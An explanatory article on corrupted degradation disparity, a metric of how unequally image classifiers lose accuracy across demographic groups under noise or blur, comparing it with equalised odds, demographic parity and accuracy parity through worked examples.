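# Corrupted degradation disparity: measuring unequal robustness across demographic groups

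## Corrupted inputs, demographic groups and three fairness criteria

Corrupted degradation disparity (CDD) measures unequal robustness in machine learning. It is the difference between the accuracy a model loses on one demographic group and the accuracy it loses on another when its inputs are degraded, for example by noise or blur. *FairSAM* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for image classifiers. Developers usually train these models on carefully curated images, but in use the models receive whatever people upload from their phones, including pictures damaged in transmission. If poor image quality reduces accuracy more for one group than for another, a model that treated both groups alike in testing may stop doing so in use.

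### Accuracy by group

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. The classifiers in this literature are mostly neural networks that take an image and return a label. A developer trains the network on examples with known labels, then evaluates it on a separate test set. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the network labels correctly.

A single accuracy figure for a whole test set can hide large differences between groups of people. Evaluators can find these differences by splitting the test set by a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as gender or age that the dataset records for each person, and computing accuracy for each group. Dai and colleagues did this with ResNet-18, a small and widely used image network, which judged whether faces in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, had big noses. Accuracy on clean images was 82.3%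 overall, but 85.7% for one age group and 71.7% for the other. The overall figure is closer to 85.7% because most of the photographs are of people in that group.

By convention, the evaluator names one group advantaged and the other disadvantaged before looking at any results. The accuracy gap is the advantaged group's accuracy minus the disadvantaged group's on a stated dataset. In the CelebA example, the gap is 14 percentage points. The gap can also be negative, because the group named advantaged may have the lower accuracy. Dai and colleagues trained the same kind of network to classify gender on FairFace, a dataset with roughly equal numbers of people in each group, and again split the results by age. Clean accuracy was 74.0% for the advantaged group and 83.0% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of minus 9 points.

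Testing face systems on each demographic group separately became common after Buolamwini and Gebru showed in 2018 that commercial gender classifiers made the most errors on darker-skinned women. *CIFA* (2026), a paper on auditing face-analysis systems, builds on that result and adds that lighting, image quality and pose interact with demographic attributes, so a system's failures on a group may appear only under certain conditions.

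### Corruption at test time

A corruption is a change to an input at test time that is not designed to fool the model and does not change the correct answer. Examples include blur, snow or heavy compression in photographs, and street noise or wind in speech recordings.

The standard way to test for this comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced the benchmark ImageNet-C. It uses algorithms to degrade the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. There are 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, so every image has 75 corrupted versions.

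| Family | Corruption types and what they imitate |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (low light); shot noise (random variation in the light reaching a sensor); impulse noise (bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus; frosted glass; motion (a fast-moving camera); zoom (a camera moving quickly towards the object) |
| Weather | Snow; frost (ice crystals on the lens); fog; brightness (changing daylight) |
| Digital | Contrast; elastic transformation (stretching or shrinking small regions); pixelation (enlarging a low-resolution image); JPEG compression |

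The algorithms vary the corruption even within one type and severity, so no two images get the same fog, for example. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied four extra types, one for each family, so researchers can tune their methods without using the main 15. Some later papers include these and count 19 types.

The protocol has a condition attached. The network should not train on the benchmark's corruptions, because the aim is to find out how it copes with damage it has not met before. Other kinds of training data and ordinary image augmentation, such as cropping, are acceptable. The evaluator then measures the error rate on clean images, and after that the error rate for each corruption type at each severity. To combine the results, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's errors over the five severities of a type and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as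 a baseline:

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] ÷ [E_AlexNet(1,c) + … + E_AlexNet(5,c)]

Here E(s,c) is the error rate under corruption c at severity s. The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruption types. ResNet-50, which misclassified 23.9% of clean images, had a mean corruption error of 76.7%, so it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. A variant, relative corruption error, subtracts each model's clean error first. ImageNet-C tests object recognition, so none of these figures involves demographic groups. Dai and colleagues used its noise settings and applied snow, Gaussian noise and blur to photographs of people.

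Severity levels are comparable only within a single corruption type. Fog tends to hide an object more than a brightness change at the same level does, which is why Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by a baseline. In tests of CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text, *SwordBench* (2026) found that Gaussian noise visibly hurt accuracy from severity 3, but shot noise only from severity 4. It omitted severity 5 because corruption at that level often hides the object completely, so a wrong answer reveals little about the model.

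Since 2019 the condition about training has also become harder to meet. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that the large image collections developers now gather from the web already contain blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. They easily found images resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions by searching one such collection, LAION, for the corruptions' names. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect training on those corruptions, and scores on it have begun to level off. Their replacement benchmark uses six deliberately artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture out of small tiles that are other pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich had judged the classifiers of their day far below human level on corrupted images, but on the new distortions the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. For CDD, this means that "trained on clean data"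 describes a network trained from scratch on a curated set of faces, but may not describe a model first trained on web-scale data, even if it was later fine-tuned only on clean photographs.

### Adversarial inputs and corrupted training data

Research on adversarial examples also alters inputs at test time, but there an attacker searches for the small change that will make a particular model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the contrast in two expressions. For a classifier f, an image x and its true label y:

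Corruption robustness: the average, over corruptions c, of P(f(c(x)) = y)

Adversarial robustness: the minimum, over changes δ smaller than a budget b, of P(f(x + δ) = y)

The upper line averages over corruptions that arise independently of the model, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the world. The lower line takes the minimum, which is the worst case. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. CDD is an average-case measure, since it concerns corruptions such as poor lighting, which are not chosen to make the model fail.

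"Corruption" can also mean damage to the training data, a use that is easier to confuse with this one because those papers also deal with groups and robustness. In *Multigroup Robustness*, Hu, Peale and Shen (2024) study datasets in which someone has flipped labels or added and deleted records. The damage may be concentrated in part of the population, as when one group answers a survey less truthfully. They seek learning algorithms that guarantee, for every group, that the model's average prediction shifts by no more than the amount of damage to that group's own records, plus a small tolerance.

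Ordinary training does not give this guarantee, and their simplest example shows why. Suppose a learner can only predict 1 for everyone or 0 for everyone, and the true labels split almost evenly. The learner picks the more common label. Flipping a few labels in one group can change which label is more common, which changes the prediction for everyone, including groups whose records were not altered.

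*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) considers a learner that tries to satisfy a fairness constraint while an adversary controls a fixed share of the training data. The smaller a group is, the more easily the adversary can make a fair classifier appear to treat that group unfairly.

In both papers, damage to the training data changes the resulting model. CDD applies to a model already trained on clean data, and only the images it receives afterwards are degraded. A guarantee against mislabelled training records therefore does not cover degraded images, such as those taken through a dirty lens.

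### Three fairness criteria

The usual definitions of group fairness need a little notation. Let Y be the true label, Ŷ the model's prediction and A the group, each equal to 0 or 1. A label of 1 is "positive", which need not mean welcome: in a medical test it may mean that the patient is ill. Two rates describe how the model behaves within group a:

True positive rate: TPR(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a)

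False positive rate: FPR(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

The true positive rate is the share of real positives that the model finds. The false positive rate is the share of real negatives that it wrongly marks as positive.

**Demographic parity** requires that both groups receive the positive prediction equally often:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Demographic parity requires each group to receive positive decisions at the same rate, whatever the true labels. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two objections to it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A lender could satisfy it by approving creditworthy applicants from one group and uncreditworthy applicants from the other, as long as the two groups' approval rates match. It also rules out a perfectly accurate predictor whenever the positive outcome is more common in one group.

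**Equalised odds** is the criterion Hardt and colleagues proposed instead. It requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires that people with the same true label face the same chance of a mistake, whatever their group. A perfect predictor always satisfies it. Hardt and colleagues define a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only that the true positive rates match across groups.

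**Accuracy parity** requires that the model be right equally often in both groups:

P(Ŷ = Y | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = Y | A = 1)

According to *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025), this criterion protects equally reliable predictions for every group. Some papers, including *Maximal Fairness* (2023), call it "overall accuracy equality". The formula does not depend on which label counts as positive, so it applies directly to tasks with many categories.

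A model can meet one of these criteria and fail the others. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, write a classifier's error as a weighted sum of its error on real positives and its error on real negatives. The weights depend on the base rate, the share of real positives. In terms of accuracy, with π(a) as the base rate of group a:

Accuracy(a) = π(a) × TPR(a) + (1 − π(a)) × (1 − FPR(a))

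An invented screening test has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 20% in each of two groups of 1,000 patients.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 500 | 200 |
| Ill patients the test flags | 450 | 180 |
| Healthy patients the test flags | 100 | 160 |
| All flagged patients | 550 | 340 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 82% |

Equalised odds holds exactly. Accuracy parity fails by 3 points and demographic parity by 21, only because illness is more common in group 0. Accuracy parity can also hold while equalised odds fails, for example when a test makes 100 mistakes in each group, but they are all missed illnesses in one group and all false alarms in the other.

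A related measure, worst-group accuracy, is the model's lowest accuracy in any group. It gives the accuracy of one group, whereas the three criteria compare groups, and it works for any number of groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) used it on CelebA, with hair colour as the label and gender as the attribute. Combining the two gave four groups, and the smallest, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. An ordinary network reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in its worst group. Because these groups depend on hair colour as well as gender, a worst-group accuracy for blond men cannot be used as the accuracy for all men.

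### Criteria computed on one dataset

Hardt and colleagues call their criterion "oblivious", meaning that an evaluator can check it from the joint distribution of true label, prediction and group alone, without looking at the inputs. The same holds for demographic parity and accuracy parity. In practice, the evaluator checks a criterion by tabulating these three variables for one test set, usually a clean one. Corrupting the images changes the predictions, so the evaluator has to make the table again.

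Mathematical guarantees that fairness will carry over to new data rest on conditions that corruption breaks. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that a classifier that satisfies equalised odds still satisfies it when base rates change, even by different amounts in different groups. Their proof assumes that the distribution of inputs stays the same for people with a given label in a given group. Blur violates this assumption because it changes the inputs but not the labels or groups.

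Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, regard a fairness figure from a single sample as unreliable. They compute the worst value it could take over all datasets within a set distance of that sample, holding labels and groups fixed. This worst case allows for changes in the inputs but does not represent any particular corruption.

Suppose two face classifiers are each 90% accurate for both groups on clean photographs, so neither has an accuracy gap. On blurred photographs, the first falls to 80% for both groups, while the second falls to 85% for one group and 70% for the other. An evaluator who tested the second classifier only on blurred photographs would find a 15-point gap but could not tell whether the blur had caused it.

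## How corrupted degradation disparity is defined and computed

To separate the effect of the blur from a gap that existed already, the evaluator needs each group's accuracy on clean photographs as well as on blurred ones. That makes four figures, which Dai and colleagues reduce to one. They start with the amount each group loses, which they call its corrupted degradation, and then take the difference between the two groups:

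Corrupted degradation of group s: Δp(s) = |M(clean, s) − M(corrupted, s)|

Corrupted degradation disparity: Δp = |Δp(s⁺) − Δp(s⁻)|

Here s⁺ is the advantaged group, s⁻ is the disadvantaged group, and M(clean, s) is the model's performance on clean images of people in group s. The vertical bars mean only the size of a difference counts. M can be any performance measure. The experiments use accuracy, so CDD is not limited to yes-or-no tasks. A CDD of zero means both groups lost the same amount of performance. The highest possible value is 1, or 100 percentage points.

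An evaluator can compute CDD for a finished model without retraining it or looking inside it. The evaluator runs the model on a test set that records each person's true label and group, corrupts the images, runs the model again, and calculates each group's accuracy in both runs. Each result applies only to one task and one corruption at one severity. Dai and colleagues used snow at severity 3 for the network that judged whether celebrities had big noses, Gaussian noise at severity 3 for a network that judged whether celebrities had blond hair, and Gaussian noise at severity 5 for gender classification on FairFace.

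### A worked example with chest X-rays

One test uses CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays labelled with the conditions they show. Dai and colleagues split the patients by gender and report results for an untreated model, meaning one they trained without any method for improving fairness or robustness.

| | Group A | Group B | A minus B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean X-rays | 80.95% | 81.88% | −0.93 |
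| Accuracy on corrupted X-rays | 78.30% | 63.85% | 14.45 |
| Drop (points) | 2.65 | 18.03 | −15.38 |

The CDD is 15.38 points. On clean X-rays, the two groups' accuracies were less than one point apart, with group B slightly ahead. An evaluator who tested only on clean images would have had no reason to expect that corruption would reduce group B's accuracy almost seven times as much as group A's.

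The example shows the arithmetic well, but it is weak evidence about medical imaging. The results table omits the type and severity of the corruption applied to the X-rays. It must also contain some misprints, because in three places the overall accuracy lies outside the range of the two group accuracies, which is impossible for an average of the two. The test set was probably small too. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) reports that CheXpert's radiologist-labelled test set has 234 images, and the published overall accuracies mostly fit that number. Each group would then have only about 100 images.

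### CDD as a change in the accuracy gap

The bottom right figure in the table, −15.38, follows from the two figures above it: −0.93 minus 14.45. This is true in general. Write A(s) for a group's accuracy on clean images and C(s) for its accuracy on corrupted ones. The difference between the two drops is then:

drop(s⁻) − drop(s⁺) = [A(s⁻) − C(s⁻)] − [A(s⁺) − C(s⁺)]

Rearranging the four terms gives:

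drop(s⁻) − drop(s⁺) = [C(s⁺) − C(s⁻)] − [A(s⁺) − A(s⁻)]

The first bracket on the right is the accuracy gap on corrupted data, and the second is the accuracy gap on clean data. So the extra accuracy the disadvantaged group loses equals the amount by which the gap shifts in the advantaged group's favour. If neither group's accuracy rises, CDD is the size of that shift.

When the two groups have equal accuracy on clean data, the second bracket is zero, so CDD equals the accuracy gap on corrupted data and adds no further information. The face classifier's accuracy fell from 90% for both groups to 85% for one and 70% for the other on blurred photographs. The drops of 5 and 20 points give a CDD of 15 points, the same as the gap between 85% and 70%. The chest X-ray model is close to this case, since its gap of 14.45 points on corrupted data is within one point of its CDD.

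CDD adds information when the clean gap is not zero. The other three untreated models that Dai and colleagues tested each had a clean gap of several points. Figures in this table are in percentage points.

| Task, groups and corruption | Clean gap | Corrupted gap | CDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big nose, by age, snow (CelebA) | 14.01 | 21.48 | 7.47 |
| Blond hair, by gender, Gaussian noise (CelebA) | 4.51 | 15.28 | 10.77 |
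| Gender, by age, Gaussian noise (FairFace) | −9.00 | −5.96 | 3.04 |

The nose classifier has a gap of more than 21 points on snowy photographs, the largest in the table, but about two-thirds of that gap already existed on the clean photographs. The hair classifier has a smaller gap on corrupted photographs, most of which appeared with the noise. The nose classifier therefore ranks worse by corrupted gap, and the hair classifier ranks worse by CDD. Both rankings are valid because the corrupted gap measures how unequal a model is in poor conditions, while CDD measures how much those conditions changed the inequality.

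In the FairFace model, the group that the evaluators had named disadvantaged was 9 points ahead on clean photographs and about 6 points ahead on noisy ones. Noise narrowed the gap, but the CDD is still 3.04 points because the outer absolute value treats narrowing and widening the same way. A reader who sees only the CDD would probably assume that corruption had made the model more unequal.

A related experiment gives a larger example. Dai and colleagues apply the same formula to a change of dataset, with accuracy on CelebA in place of clean accuracy and accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, another collection of face photographs, in place of corrupted accuracy. They compare models trained with SAM, a method meant to make networks more robust, and GroupSAM, a variant aimed at the disadvantaged group. With SAM the gap went from 15.47 points to 17.57, a disparity of 2.10. With GroupSAM it went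 from 15.28 points to −3.37, a disparity of 18.65. The GroupSAM model ended with its two groups much closer together and received by far the worse score. (It was also right less than 60% of the time for both groups, so it was hardly a success.)

Because CDD is the difference between the corrupted gap and the clean gap, readers can't recover either gap from CDD alone. A CDD of 7.47 could mean that the gap grew from zero to 7.47 points or from 30 to 37.47. A paper that reports both gaps with their signs, or all four accuracies, lets readers calculate CDD and also see how large the gaps are.

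### Clean training data or clean test data

Dai and colleagues formally define M(clean, s) as the model's performance on "clean training" data, the images it learned from, and M(corrupted, s) as its performance on corrupted test data. Their results tables, however, list both clean and corrupted accuracy under the heading "Test Data", so the baseline there is accuracy on clean test images.

The choice affects the result because networks usually do better on images they have trained on than on new ones. If the evaluator took the definition literally, each group's loss would have two parts:

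training accuracy − corrupted test accuracy = (training accuracy − clean test accuracy) + (clean test accuracy − corrupted test accuracy)

The first bracket measures overfitting, the accuracy a model loses on new, uncorrupted images. Only the second bracket measures the effect of corruption. If the model overfits more on one group than on the other, the difference between the two groups' first brackets becomes part of the disparity and looks like unequal robustness.

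The hair-colour network trained by Sagawa and colleagues shows how large this error could be. It reached at least 99.9% accuracy in every group on the training images, but only 41.1% in its worst group on the test images. With training data as the baseline, accuracy would appear to drop by about 5 points on average and nearly 59 in the worst group, even with no corruption applied. A split by gender alone would show a much smaller effect, since blond men are only a small share of all men.

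Overfitting tends to be worse in smaller groups, so a baseline measured on training data would usually exaggerate minorities' losses. In another test, Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with a strong penalty to discourage overfitting. The smallest group still lost 15.4 points between training and test images, compared with 1.0 for the largest.

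The size of the error also depends on the training procedure. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training on CelebA early, accuracy in the worst group was 14.2% on training images and 25.0% on test images, so at least one group did better on the test images. Researchers use CDD mainly to compare training methods, which differ in how much they overfit. If the baseline were training accuracy, a method that only reduced overfitting in the smaller group could appear to make the model more evenly robust to snow or noise.

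Hendrycks and Dietterich avoid the problem in ImageNet-C by measuring relative corruption error against the error on clean versions of the same held-out images. Every corrupted image has a clean counterpart with the same content and label, so any change in accuracy comes from the corruption. The results tables for CDD are consistent with this practice, and "clean training" in the definition is best read as a mistake for "clean test".

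### Groups whose accuracy rises

Taking the absolute value of each group's loss also hides whether accuracy fell or rose. Suppose noise lowers one group's accuracy from 90% to 85% and raises the other's from 80% to 85%. Both groups have a corrupted degradation of 5 points, so the CDD is zero, even though the accuracy gap has shrunk from 10 points to zero.

The inner absolute values make no difference if both groups lose accuracy or both gain it. If one loses and the other gains, the definition subtracts the sizes of the two changes when it should add them. The result is then too small by twice the smaller change, which in this invented example is 10 points.

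Corruption improved the advantaged group's accuracy for two of the models that Dai and colleagues tested on blond hair, FairReg and Reweighed. FairReg adds a fairness term to the training objective, and Reweighed gives training examples different weights. The table below compares the published CDD with the values calculated from each group's accuracy, first using the absolute values in the definition and then keeping the signs. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative drop means that accuracy rose.

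| Model | Advantaged group's drop | Disadvantaged group's drop | CDD as defined | CDD with signs kept | CDD as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.06 | 10.83 | 10.77 | 10.77 | 10.77 |
| FairReg | −2.81 | 10.94 | 8.13 | 13.75 | 8.13 |
| Reweighed | −0.74 | 10.56 | 9.82 | 11.30 | 11.30 |

The published CDD for FairReg follows the definition, but the one for Reweighed fits only if the signs are kept. Both methods have a lower CDD than the untreated model under the definition as written, and a higher one if the signs are kept. Because the published column mixes the two conventions, FairReg appears to have reduced the disparity and Reweighed to have increased it. In the chest X-ray results, corruption also raises one group's accuracy for GroupDRO, a method that trains for the worst-off group. The published CDD there, 10.00 points, follows the definition, so Reweighed is probably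 the exception.

The FairReg row lists the disadvantaged group's clean accuracy as 95.32%, but the published drop and the overall accuracy both fit 93.52%, so two digits were probably swapped. The tables contain similar errors elsewhere. They list the untreated FairFace model's drop for the disadvantaged group as 20.88 points, but the accuracies give 20.08. The CDD beside it is correct. Readers can catch such errors by repeating the subtraction, since the tables include the accuracies.

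The make-up of the test set suggests why accuracy rose for men. According to *ExMap* (2024), the CelebA test set contains 7,535 men who are not blond and 180 who are, against 9,767 women who are not blond and 2,480 who are. A program that answered "not blond" to every photograph would be right for 97.7% of the men and 79.8% of the women. Judging by their share of the images, men are the advantaged group here. With noise, FairReg's accuracy rose from 94.4% to 97.2% for men and fell from 93.5% to 82.6% for women, so both figures moved towards that program's. Noise probably made the network answer "not blond" more often, which would raise its accuracy for men, nearly all of whom are not blond, even though it had become worse at recognising hair colour.

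The simplest remedy is to leave out the inner absolute values and define CDD as the absolute difference between the two signed drops. CDD then always equals the size of the change in the accuracy gap, even when one group's accuracy rises. This definition also works for measures where a lower score is better, such as error rate, because switching from accuracy to error rate only reverses the sign of both drops, which doesn't change their absolute difference.

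### Averaging over several runs

Training a network involves chance, so researchers often train the same model several times and average the results. Whether they average before or after computing CDD can change the result. Suppose the disadvantaged group loses 4 points more than the advantaged group in one run and 4 points less in the next. Computing CDD for each run and then averaging the two values gives 4 points. Averaging the accuracies first gives zero, because the differences cancel.

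Averaging the accuracies before computing CDD shows whether the training method consistently favours one group. Averaging the CDD values instead shows how unequal a single trained model is likely to be, which is closer to what someone using that model would want to know.

Dai and colleagues report repeated runs on FairFace for 13 settings of their own training method. In every setting, the mean CDD exactly equals the CDD computed from the averaged accuracies. This would also happen if the same group had lost more accuracy in every run, but the spread makes that doubtful for at least one setting, where the mean CDD is 1.13 points and the standard deviation is 2.76. The sign of the difference probably varied between runs, so that the differences partly cancelled out in the average.

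An evaluator who combines several corruptions faces the same choice. If fog lowers accuracy more for one group and noise lowers it more for the other, averaging the accuracies over both corruptions can produce a CDD near zero even though the model is unequal under each.

### More than two groups

The basic definition covers two groups. For more, Dai and colleagues propose computing the corrupted degradation of every group and taking the largest difference between any two:

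Δp(multi) = the maximum of |Δp(s) − Δp(s′)| over all pairs of groups s and s′

The result is always the largest degradation minus the smallest, so there is no need to compare every pair. With two groups, the formula gives the ordinary CDD.

The groups can be the values of one attribute, such as several age bands, or combinations of attributes, such as gender and age together. Combinations can expose differences that separate tests miss. Imagine four groups of equal size with these drops, in percentage points:

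| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 2 | 10 |
| Men | 10 | 2 |

Women and men each lose 6 points on average, as do younger and older people, so the CDD is zero for both gender and age. Across the four groups that combine gender and age, the CDD is 8 points.

Splitting groups more finely can never reduce this figure, provided that the evaluator keeps the signs of the drops. The drop for women as a whole is the average of the drops for younger and older women, weighted by their numbers, so one subgroup's drop is at least as large as the overall drop and the other's is no larger. The range of drops therefore cannot shrink. Evaluators should compare two models on the same set of groups, because a model tested on eight groups will tend to have a higher figure than the same model tested on two.

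Because the formula takes a maximum, it depends only on the two groups at the extremes. If one group out of eight loses 20 points and the rest lose 5, the result is 15 points. It is also 15 points if four groups lose 20 and four lose 5, although corruption then harms many more people. Dai and colleagues leave testing the extension to future work.

### Changes since the first version

Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their paper, *FairSAM: Fair Classification on Corrupted Data Through Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, on 29 March 2025. The revised version, reviewed on OpenReview, has "Corrupted Image Data" in its title. In the first version's tables, CDD is already the difference between two groups' losses, but the text sometimes calls it "Corrupted Degradation Bias".

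The revision adds the chest X-ray experiment and the comparison with GroupDRO, so the worked example above does not appear in the 2025 version. It also adds the formula for more than two groups and states that the experiments cover only attributes with two values. The revision reports means and standard deviations for some results, while the first version's tables give only single figures. The abstract is also more cautious. In 2025 it said that the proposed training method "successfully reconciles" robustness and fairness, and it now says that the method "balances" them.

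## How it differs from demographic parity, equalised odds and accuracy parity

A model can satisfy equalised odds or demographic parity on both clean and corrupted images and still have a large CDD. It can also have a CDD of zero and violate both criteria on the corrupted images. Three invented cases show how. In each, a model classifies patients as ill or healthy from chest X-rays, with 1,000 patients in each of two groups. On clean X-rays, it correctly identifies 90% of the ill patients and 90% of the healthy ones in both groups, so its accuracy is 90% for each group. Blur then lowers some of these rates.

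The share of healthy patients whom the model correctly clears is the true negative rate (TNR), which is one minus the false positive rate. A group's accuracy is the average of its TPR and TNR, weighted by its base rate π(a), here the share of the group that is ill. Blur does not change who is ill, so a group's drop is the same weighted average of the falls in the two rates:

Drop(a) = π(a) × [fall in TPR(a)] + (1 − π(a)) × [fall in TNR(a)]

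| Case and group | Base rate | TPR, blurred | TNR, blurred | Accuracy, blurred | Drop (points) | Share marked ill, clean → blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal base rates, A | 50% | 60% | 90% | 75% | 15 | 50% → 35% |
| Unequal base rates, B | 20% | 60% | 90% | 84% | 6 | 26% → 20% |
| Opposite errors, A | 50% | 70% | 90% | 80% | 10 | 50% → 40% |
| Opposite errors, B | 50% | 90% | 70% | 80% | 10 | 50% → 60% |
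| Harm to one group, A | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 20 | 50% → 50% |
| Harm to one group, B | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 50% → 50% |

### Unequal base rates

In the first case, blur raises the share of ill patients the model misses from 10% to 40% in each group and does not affect the results of healthy patients. Equalised odds holds before and after the blur, but the CDD is 9 points because half of group A is ill, compared with a fifth of group B. The blur causes the model to misclassify 150 more patients in group A and 60 more in group B.

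When equalised odds holds on both sets of images, each rate falls by the same amount in both groups. Subtracting one drop from the other, with their signs kept, then gives:

CDD = |π(A) − π(B)| × |fall in TPR − fall in TNR|

Here that is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Zhao and colleagues derive a matching formula for a single dataset. Under equalised odds, the accuracy gap equals the difference in base rates times the difference between the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of real positives that the model misses). On clean X-rays both error rates are 10%, so there is no gap. On blurred ones the false positive rate is still 10% but the false negative rate is 40%, so the gap is again 9 points.

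If corruption lowers both rates equally, the formula gives zero whatever the base rates are. The result is largest when corruption pushes the model towards one answer, because then one rate falls while the other rises.

A difference in base rates could account for the whole of one published result. Noise lowered the accuracy of the untreated hair-colour network that Dai and colleagues tested on CelebA by 10.83 points on women and 0.06 on men, a CDD of 10.77. In the CelebA test set, 20.2% of women and 2.3% of men are blond. A network that correctly classified 73.1% of blond people and 98.3% of everyone else on clean photographs, and 14.3% and 99.6% on noisy ones, regardless of sex, would reproduce all four published accuracies to within 0.1 points. The figures are therefore compatible with a network that satisfied equalised odds on both clean and noisy photographs. Dai and colleagues' network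 probably didn't, since the hair-colour network that Sagawa and colleagues trained did far worse on blond men than on any other group. But Dai and colleagues publish only accuracies, which aren't enough to check this.

CDD also changes when the same model moves to a different population. If 20% of both groups at a clinic are ill, the X-ray model's accuracy falls by 6 points for each group and the CDD is zero. If half of group A is ill and only 5% of group B, the CDD is 13.5 points. Moving the model would not change either group's true and false positive rates, as long as only the base rates differ between the two places. Asiaee and Aryan prove this for any function of the inputs, including blurring, so the result also covers error rates on blurred X-rays. An evaluator who publishes the falls in TPR and TNR for each group therefore lets a clinic work out the CDD for its own patients.

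The definition of CDD also allows evaluators to replace accuracy with balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of TPR and TNR. Both groups would then lose 15 points, so the CDD would be zero. Whether this is better depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The difference between 150 and 60 wrong results shows that the blur harms more people in one group than the other, but not that an ill patient in group A is worse off than an ill patient in group B.

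### Opposite errors

In the second case, blur causes 100 new errors in each group, so the CDD is zero. In group A, the model now marks 100 ill patients as healthy, while in group B it marks 100 healthy patients as ill. Equalised odds fails because the true positive and false positive rates each differ by 20 points between the groups. Demographic parity also fails by 20 points, because the model marks 40% of group A as ill and 60% of group B.

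Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, so a CDD computed from accuracy cannot distinguish a missed illness from a false alarm. Balanced accuracy does not help, since it also falls by 10 points in both groups. An evaluator could weight the errors by the harm they do. If one missed illness counts as much as five false alarms, the blur does five times as much damage in group A as in group B. But someone has to choose the weights, and a reader who disagrees with them still needs the separate error rates.

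### Harm to one group

In the third case, blur lowers both rates from 90% to 70% for group A and leaves group B's results unchanged. The CDD is 20 points, but demographic parity holds on both the clean and the blurred X-rays. The model misses 100 more ill patients in group A and marks 100 more healthy ones as ill, so it still marks 500 people as ill. Even if blur made the model's output for group A a coin toss, it would still mark half of the group as ill, and demographic parity would hold.

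Corruption can appear to improve demographic parity. In the case with unequal base rates, the difference between the two groups' shares marked ill shrank from 24 points to 15. When equalised odds holds, this difference equals the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). The second factor fell from 0.8 to 0.5 as the model became worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones. If it could not tell them apart at all, TPR would equal FPR and demographic parity would hold exactly.

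Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove a general version of this. When base rates differ, a score that satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds contains no information about the true label. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) recommends checking for unequal base rates before relying on demographic parity. Corrupted images are another reason to check, because a shrinking gap in positive predictions may only mean that the model has stopped working.

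### Comparing two conditions

Each standard criterion describes a model's behaviour on one dataset. In the case where blur harms one group, an evaluator with only clean X-rays would find that all three criteria hold. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, describe two classifiers that label the same points with 100% accuracy. A small change to the inputs could alter the first classifier's answers for 70% of one subgroup and 30% of the other, and the second classifier's answers for 30% of each subgroup. The standard criteria give the same results for both classifiers, and Nanda and colleagues call their measure "orthogonal and complementary" to those criteria.

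Accuracy parity is the criterion closest to CDD. If it holds on both clean and corrupted images, the CDD is zero. Parity on only one of the two sets doesn't guarantee this. If one group's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and the other's from 85% to 80%, accuracy parity holds on corrupted images but the CDD is 5 points. A CDD of zero doesn't guarantee accuracy parity either, because corruption may leave an existing gap unchanged.

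Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, also define fairness by comparing conditions, but the change they consider is in the mix of groups in the population. They call a model fair if its predictions stay stable as that mix shifts. In their example, a model gives a positive prediction to 80% of one group and 40% of the other. As the population shifts from only the first group to only the second, the overall rate of positive predictions falls from 80% to 40%. This 40-point range equals the demographic parity gap. They prove a similar result for equal opportunity, where the mix of groups shifts among people whose true label is positive.

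These shifts change how many people of each group the model sees, but not what their images look like, so a guarantee against them does not cover changes in image quality. For example, the model that blur harms only for group A marks half of each group as ill on both clean and blurred X-rays, whatever the mix of groups. It is therefore perfectly stable in this sense, even though blur lowers its accuracy on group A by 20 points.

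### Degradation versions of the standard criteria

The simplest remedy is to recompute the standard criteria on the corrupted images. Equalised odds on blurred X-rays would reveal both the opposite errors and the harm to one group. But, as with accuracy, it would not show how much of the difference the blur caused.

To find that out, an evaluator can apply the idea behind CDD to each rate separately:

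TPR disparity = |fall in TPR(A) − fall in TPR(B)|

FPR disparity = |rise in FPR(A) − rise in FPR(B)|

Positive-rate disparity = |change in positive predictions(A) − change in positive predictions(B)|

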